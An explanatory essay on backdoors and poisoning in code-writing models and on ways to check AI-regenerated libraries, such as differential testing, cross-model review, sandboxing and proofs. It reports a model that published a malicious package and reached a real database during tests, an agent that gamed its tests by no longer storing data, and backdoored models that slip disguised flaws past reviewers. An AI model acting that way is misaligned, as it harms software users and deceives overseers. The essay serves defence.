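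Subliminal learning has two important limits. It requires both models to have the same starting weights, so Claude shouldn't be able to pass a trait to GPT this way, though Anthropic could still pass one between versions of Claude if it built them on the same pretrained model. The second limit, given in the 2026 paper's title, concerns LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If subliminal learning depends on LoRA, it may matter little in training that changes all the weights.

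Clarke and colleagues used LoRA for all their language models, including those that learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. But their finding about clean data doesn't depend on LoRA, since it also held in a small image classifier in which they trained all the weights.

CrowdStrike's tests are weak evidence that a bias in code security can spread from one model to another. A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers showed largely the same pattern as R1, often more strongly. Llama and R1 don't share starting weights, so ordinary learning from the content of the answers is a likelier explanation than subliminal learning. But CrowdStrike doesn't show how the original Llama model reacted to the same descriptions, so it may already have had some of the bias.

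A model can also become less safe through repeated training on its own answers, without any outside poison. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models repeatedly answered harmless questions and trained on their own safe answers. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply, reaching 83% for Qwen3 14B and 70% for Phi-4 14B on one test, and 24% and 21% on another. The researchers had selected questions that would cause this, and randomly chosen harmless questions did not, so such an accident is possible but probably not common. They measured general safety, not the security of the models' code.

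BadSeek only partly resembles Thompson's compiler backdoor, though a reader of Schneier's post on BadSeek wrote that Thompson's backdoor had "finally come true". Thompson's backdoor copied itself exactly into each new compiler. BadSeek puts backdoors in programs, but nothing in Schneier's account suggests that it would pass that tendency to the next model. In the experiments on spread between models, models passed on a preference, a language or a general loss of safety, and the strength of the effect varied. None of the experiments showed a code backdoor passing through several generations.

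A developer can also break the chain more easily than Thompson's victims could, because pretraining a new model starts from random weights and uses a great deal of text from other sources. The old model can then affect the new one only through the data and software it contributed. Anthropic's use of Claude for research code is the closest parallel to a compiler that compiles its successor, although people and other tools also check that work.

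### Whether it has happened

None of the studies and reports discussed here documents a backdoor planted in a regenerated library through training data. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, because few people read a library that exists in only one project, and a developer who found a suspicious omission would probably fix it as an ordinary mistake. Even someone who suspected an attack would have trouble tracing it to a few hundred documents in a private training set.

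Reading more libraries would help only up to a point. Suppose researchers examined 1,000 regenerated libraries, chosen at random, and found no backdoors. A standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence, of

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%.

The rule assumes that the researchers would have recognised every backdoor. It also covers only the circumstances in which those libraries were written, so a model that adds a backdoor only for one company could still pass.

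The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. If a popular model often put the same obvious backdoor into ordinary code, many developers would have received it, and some would probably have noticed. A flaw that looked ordinary or appeared only under a rare condition could escape notice for much longer. People took two and a half months to notice flatmap-stream, even though it was in a public registry under its own name.

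### Poisoning a model or compromising a package

An attacker who wants to harm a library's users can still compromise the library. The first ChainDrop infections required one maintainer's account. The xz attack took over two years, and Cox estimated its cost at up to about $2 million. A model has also carried out a small attack of this kind during a security exercise. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a configuration mistake gave Claude internet access during Anthropic tests that were meant to be offline. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key that gave Claude access to a real security company's database. Each of the four incidents in Anthropic's review took a single copy of a model about 10 to 34 hours.

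| | Malicious package | Poisoned web text | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A publishing account or a new package | The ability to publish online | Control of a model that people download or use |
| Main cost | Gaining access or a maintainer's trust | Unknown, since nobody has shown a complete attack | Training the model and getting people to use it |
| Reach | Everyone who installs the package | Possibly everyone who uses the model | Everyone who uses the altered model |
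| Control over the harmful code | Exact | Low | Fairly high |
| Time until it works | Minutes to months | At least until the next model's release | As soon as people use the model |

Writing 250 documents costs an attacker very little, and the main difficulty is uncertainty. Attackers can't choose which documents a company will keep, test the attack on its private model, or correct a mistake after training. They may wait months for a release and then find that later training removed the effect. If the attack worked, they would still have to find out which products contained the flawed code, because regenerated libraries are mostly private.

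An attacker who publishes a compromised package knows exactly what the code does and can test it beforehand. The flatmap-stream attacker used this precision to target a single wallet app. A compromised package is still much more reliable than poisoned training data for attacking a particular victim. Poisoning would suit a patient attacker who doesn't mind which companies are affected. Its effects could also last, because libraries the model had already written would remain in use after the model was withdrawn.

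Companies that train and host models have more power to do precise harm to a team that regenerates its libraries than an outsider who plants web pages does. They can choose the training data, test the result and, for a hosted model, treat one customer differently from another.

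## Checks that reduce reliance on the model

Nobody can yet rule out a backdoor by examining a large model's weights, but developers can check the library that the model wrote. They can test it, read it, limit what it can access, compare it with other models' versions, or have a program check a mathematical proof about it. These checks don't require developers to trust the model that wrote the code, as long as that model doesn't also carry them out. But each check requires them to trust something else.

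| Check | What goes in | What it can establish | What it misses | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | The new library, the original and a set of inputs | Both give the same answers for those inputs | Other inputs, and faults that both versions share | The original's answers and the choice of inputs |
| Code review | The source code and a description of its purpose | A reader found nothing wrong | Well-disguised code and missing safeguards | The reader, whether a person or a model |
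| Access limits | The running code and a list of permissions | The code can't use files or networks it doesn't need | Wrong answers | The software that enforces the limits |
| Comparison across models | Versions from several models | Where the versions differ | Faults that all the versions share | At least one model to lack the fault |
| Machine-checked proof | The code, a precise statement about it and a proof | The statement is true for every input it covers | Anything the statement leaves out | The statement, the proof checker and the software that runs the code |

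### Tests and differential testing

An ordinary test needs an input and the right answer. If the model that wrote the code also supplies the answers, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Differential testing takes the answers from the original library instead. For zerodep's modules, Ding and Stevens count any difference from the original library's output as a failure.

A developer can try a huge number of inputs, as Google did with its 30 million images, because nobody has to work out the answers by hand. When the versions differ, someone has to find out which is wrong, and Google twice found the error in the original. The test passes if both versions give the same wrong answer, so a developer who distrusts the reference library needs another source of answers, such as a published standard.

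Passing a few hundred tests is weak evidence. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 48 versions of a program that each passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million more inputs, and 21 of the 48 failed at least once. Most of those 21 failed on a few hundred inputs. If a program fails on a share *p* of all inputs, its chance of passing 200 random tests is

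(1 − p)²⁰⁰.

If a program fails on 400 inputs in a million, *p* is 0.0004 and its chance of passing is 92%. Someone planting a backdoor can choose a far rarer trigger, so extra random tests help much less against sabotage than against mistakes.

Measuring which lines of the new library the tests run also helps. Lexo's input-output pairs for flatmap-stream missed part of the malicious original, but Lamprou and colleagues report that the same pairs ran all of the regenerated version. That means no separate block of code went unused during testing, though a line that runs in a test can still misbehave on other inputs.

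Agents sometimes pass the tests without doing the job. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. Developers can make this harder by hiding some tests from the model. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) did this in *A benchmark for vericoding* because a model that sees the tests can easily write code that passes only those tests.

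### Review by people and by models

A reviewer can spot a fault by reading the code, without having to find an input that triggers it. This can work very well for a small library. For example, a function that pads text shouldn't contact a server, so a reviewer would probably notice if it did.

Human reviewers miss subtler faults, and they don't always read the code. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, notes that OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw survived two years of code review. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on agents' proposed changes: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." Karpathy later described a more careful routine for code he cares about. These examples show that review can fail, but not how often it would fail for a regenerated library.

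A missing safeguard is harder to see than a suspicious line, so reviewers need to know which safeguards the code should have. Past security advisories for the original code are a good starting point.

Models can read far more code than people can, and the best ones find subtle errors. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes finding a fault in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Deliberately disguised code is harder to catch, and Lamprou and colleagues got some past both GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. A developer who receives a clean report therefore can't tell whether the code has no problems or the model missed them.

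Sun and colleagues found that a model can usefully review its own code for mistakes, but a backdoored model might overlook a backdoor it inserted. A model from another company is a better reviewer. It should report problems without editing the file, because if it could edit, its provider could also introduce a fault.

### Limits on file and network access

Access limits can prevent harm from a backdoor that nobody has found. If the operating system doesn't let a text-padding function open files or use the network, the function can't read a password file and send it to an attacker. The pure functions that Lexo can regenerate need neither files nor the network.

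A library usually runs inside the program that uses it and has all of that program's permissions. A bitcoin wallet needs the network, so its developers can't block network access for the whole app. To restrict only the library, they would have to run it as a separate process with fewer permissions or use a language that can restrict one part of a program. Passing data to and from the isolated library takes time. That may be acceptable for an image decoder, but it would be wasteful for a function that adds a few spaces.

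Code with no outside dependencies can still open files and connect to servers. Zerodep's modules import only Python's standard library, which can do both. Some modules need this access, such as the replacement for httpx, which makes web requests. A developer can restrict these modules to certain folders or servers.

Access limits don't prevent code from producing wrong results. An isolated login check can still admit the wrong person, and an isolated currency converter can still round in someone's favour. Such limits would also have done little about vinext's worst flaws, because a web framework has to handle private data and send replies over the network.

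### McDanel's cross-model score

McDanel proposes asking several models for the same code and choosing the version with the highest plausibility score from the other models. The score uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | The request |
| n | The number of models |
| Mᵢ | The model that wrote the code being scored |
| cᵢ | The code that Mᵢ wrote in answer to q |
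| wₖ | The token in position k of cᵢ |
| T | The number of tokens in cᵢ |
| Mⱼ | Another model, which judges the code |
| P(wₖ) | The probability that Mⱼ gives to wₖ after seeing all the earlier tokens |
| L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) | The average log probability of the tokens in cᵢ, according to Mⱼ |

The average for one judging model is

L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) = [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(w_T)] ÷ T.

The score averages this over the other n − 1 models and reverses the sign:

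score(cᵢ) = −[the sum of L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) for every model except Mᵢ] ÷ (n − 1).

A lower score means that the other models find the code more plausible, so the developer picks the version with the lowest one.

Suppose one model writes four tokens, a second gives each token a probability of 0.5, and a third gives each 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69 and −0.22, so the score is (0.69 + 0.22) ÷ 2, or about 0.46. If the second and third models had both given the last token a probability of 0.01 instead, the score would be about 1.49.

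McDanel doesn't report an experiment, so the paper doesn't show how often the score would catch a backdoor. The proposal also depends on two stated assumptions. The first is that the models have different origins, so that they don't all share the same hidden fault. The second is that the malicious change is large relative to the whole text, which matters because the score averages over every token.

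A second example shows why size matters. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average log probability of −0.2 and the ten tokens of a malicious change average −4. In a function of 20 tokens, the score is 2.1, which stands out clearly. In a library of 1,000 tokens, it is

(990 × 0.2 + 10 × 4) ÷ 1,000 = 0.238.

An honest version in a slightly unusual style might score 0.25 and lose to the malicious one. Scoring each function separately would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help much with a missing security check, which adds no unusual tokens.

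Plausible code can also be insecure. Most of the chatbot answers that Akhoundali and colleagues collected had the same long-standing file server flaw. A score based on what models usually write could therefore favour those answers over the few safe ones.

### Whether programs and models fail independently

Engineers had the same hope for programs written by people. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on

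3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03% of inputs. If all three fail on the same inputs, voting leaves the rate at 1%.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 and found that separately written programs often failed together. According to Ron and colleagues' summary, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

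Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. Five agent programs, running many different models, wrote 48 versions in Python, Rust or Pascal. At least two versions failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. The most common mistake was calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

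Changing the agent often didn't help. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of versions that came from different agents and had both failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three failed on 131, mainly because voting removed the worst results.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit using twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the versions had failed independently. When all five versions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Rewording the request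 made almost no difference.

Models also make similar mistakes outside programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The questions were multiple choice, with only a few wrong answers to choose from, so agreement was more likely than it would be in code. The vote also gave weak models as much weight as the best one.

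It is less clear whether better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that, on programming tests, the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. Those tests are closer to the task of regenerating a library, but they didn't include any of the strongest models of late 2026.

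McDanel's assumption of independence is therefore weakest for ordinary mistakes. It is more plausible for a backdoor that one company deliberately put into its own model, since there is no reason to expect a competitor's model to contain it. For flaws caused by poisoned web pages, its plausibility is somewhere in between, because several companies may train on the same pages. A developer who compares models can still learn from their disagreements, but agreement is weak evidence that the code is safe.

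### Specification, proof and checker

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. It begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. For a function that pads text on the left, the specification could require the result to be zero or more spaces followed by the original text, with a total length equal to the requested width or the original text's length, whichever is greater. The proof shows, through a series of logical steps, that the code meets these conditions for every text and width.

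A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that the checker can be a small program, and that either a person or a machine can write the proof. A developer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the code and the proof, because a sound checker rejects any proof that contains a false step.

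A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so trust moves to the specification and the checker. If the specification for text padding mentioned only the length, a function that returned the right number of spaces would meet it but lose the user's text. Somebody has to read the specification and decide whether it is complete enough. That is often much less work than reading the code, and the same checker can be used for many libraries.

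Until recently, proving a program correct took too much work for most developers. By 2009, researchers had proved the correctness of seL4, an operating system core written in 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or about half a day of work for each line of C.

Models have cut the cost sharply. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a program in Lean that decompresses Zstandard files. Its decompression table lists the possible states of the decoder, what each one stands for and where to go next. Several models could prove four properties of this table automatically in about 20 minutes:

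- the table has the right size;
- each symbol has the right number of states;
- each step leads to a valid state;
- for each symbol and each possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads there.

The models had to change some of the code to make the proof easier, and the finished program was about ten times slower than the standard one.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest project so far, in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The proofs are about the compiled code, so for those properties users don't have to trust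 the compiler either. They don't show that a library does everything correctly, but they cover the faults that worry its users most.

### How often models can write proved code

Success rates depend heavily on the language and the size of the task. In all three studies in the table, the models received a specification and had to write both the code and the proof. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while a Lean proof usually spells out more of them.

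| Study | Task | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly single functions in Dafny | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly single functions in Rust, with Verus | 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly single functions in Lean | 27% |
| Breen and colleagues, 2026 | 250 competition problems in Dafny | 56.4% |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 43 projects with several parts, in Lean | 27 of 43 |

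Models solve far more problems when they can correct their work. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 20 attempts and showed them the checker's error messages after each one. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5 solved only 11.6% of the same problems.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to regenerating a library, because agents had to write whole projects and prove every condition in the specification. Ten projects were too hard for every agent tested. The agents had the most trouble with properties that involve several parts of a program.

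Agents can do better when they start from existing proofs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes agents moving a formally verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks and keeping its main correctness theorem.

Before relying on a "verified" program, a developer should find out what has been proved about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating code through Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition about their results, and only 1.9% had a condition that referred to the separate specification. Dafny had checked other things, such as whether the programs would finish. The earlier method had not asked the model for conditions about results, so these figures don't measure what models can do.

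Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own method, which requires a link to the specification. Between 11% and 15% of the proved Rust programs still failed hidden tests, which suggests that many of the specifications were incomplete or wrong. Testing a program is therefore worthwhile even after proving it.

### What a correct proof can leave out

Breen and colleagues give an example of a missing requirement. They ran 52 medium-difficulty programs that Dafny had accepted. Six passed the competition's tests, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications described the right answers but didn't limit time or memory, and some of the delay came from converting the programs to Python.

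Timing can also be a security problem. Claude's password check for Django gave the right answers, but the time it took revealed usernames. A proof that the check accepts only correct passwords would not have caught this leak. Lean's creator, de Moura, uses a similar example from encryption to argue for proofs, since a proof can also show that secret data doesn't affect timing. But a proof covers timing only if someone includes that requirement.

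The original library can serve as the specification for a regenerated one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents wrote faster versions of existing programs and proved them equivalent to the originals. Such a proof for a regenerated library would be much stronger than differential testing because it would cover every input. But the new library would also keep the original's mistakes and, if the proof covered everything the original does, any backdoor in it. To leave those out, a developer has to write down which behaviour to keep.

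Models can help write specifications, but the checks then depend partly on a model again. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 got 52.3% of specifications right on the VERINA benchmark. That model is now old, but even specifications that people had reviewed contained errors. Ye and colleagues found several of these only when their agents proved that a requirement was impossible or that the reference code was wrong.

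A proof may also describe a different program from the one that runs. If a model translates a JavaScript library into Lean and proves something about the translation, the JavaScript could still behave differently. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, make this point in *The proof is in the spec* about an engineer at Anthropic who used Claude to describe Anthropic's software in Lean. The work led to 16 sets of bug fixes, but that doesn't prove that the remaining code is correct.

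### Lean-zip and its limits

The clearest example of a regenerated library with a proof is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that Claude wrote in Lean with little human guidance. It passed zlib's tests, and Claude also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. By June 2026, a maximum set by the user had replaced the theorem's fixed limit, according to a presentation by Lean (2026).

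That theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything, since a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Zlib's tests are still useful because they check that the output has the right format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which Claude tried to break lean-zip, a compression library, with 105 million automated test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the proved code, which is impressive for this kind of library. But it crashed the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, so the flaw affected other Lean programs too. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

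Checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's own checker and an independent one, nanoda, accepted it. Three days later a researcher traced the false result to a bug in Lean. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), nanoda didn't have the same bug, but one false proof could exploit different bugs in both checkers at once.

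Lean's developers fixed the problem the same day. A second checker is still worth using, since they describe other faults that only an outside checker would catch. An attacker then has to defeat both checkers, as with the two compilers in DDC.

The fault that Trail of Bits found was elsewhere, in a Lean text function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. This mismatch made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and the list for this one showed that it also relied on the compiler. Readers of a model-written proof should check that list as well as whether Lean accepts the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise advises readers to run further tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

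### Storing one version or generating a new one for every build

Once a generated library has passed its checks, the developer can pin it as they would a package, by storing that version and using it in every build. The model's provider can't change the stored copy, and the build still works if the provider withdraws the model. Zerodep gives each module a version number and records a hash of its contents, so a user can confirm that the file is still the one somebody reviewed.

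A team could instead have the model write the library again for every build. The team would benefit from improvements to the model, but each build would contain code that nobody had read. Versions from the same model differ noticeably, so a review of one doesn't cover the next. For C++ programs, Nogueira and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.76 between versions, on a scale where identical programs score 1. Other people would also find it hard to reproduce the build, and a model outage could stop it, much as the loss of left-pad stopped builds.

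Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw that the automatic tests miss, and that these chances are independent. Over 100 builds, the chance of at least one flawed version is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the team stores one version, the chance of at least one flawed build stays at 1%, but if that version is flawed, so is every build. The average share of flawed builds is the same as when the code is regenerated for each build. But storing one version lets the team put all its effort into checking one file, and it gives a dishonest provider one opportunity to tamper with the code instead of a hundred.

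A stored version doesn't receive fixes automatically, so the team still has to follow the original's advisories and generate a new version when needed. Lamprou and colleagues suggest that developers could run Lexo only before a release. The team can differentially test the new version against the old one and review the changes before storing it.

A machine-checked proof makes regenerating the library less risky. The checker can run automatically on every new version and stop the build if the proof fails. Nobody has to read the new code to confirm the properties in the specification, but a person or another model would still have to review everything else each time.
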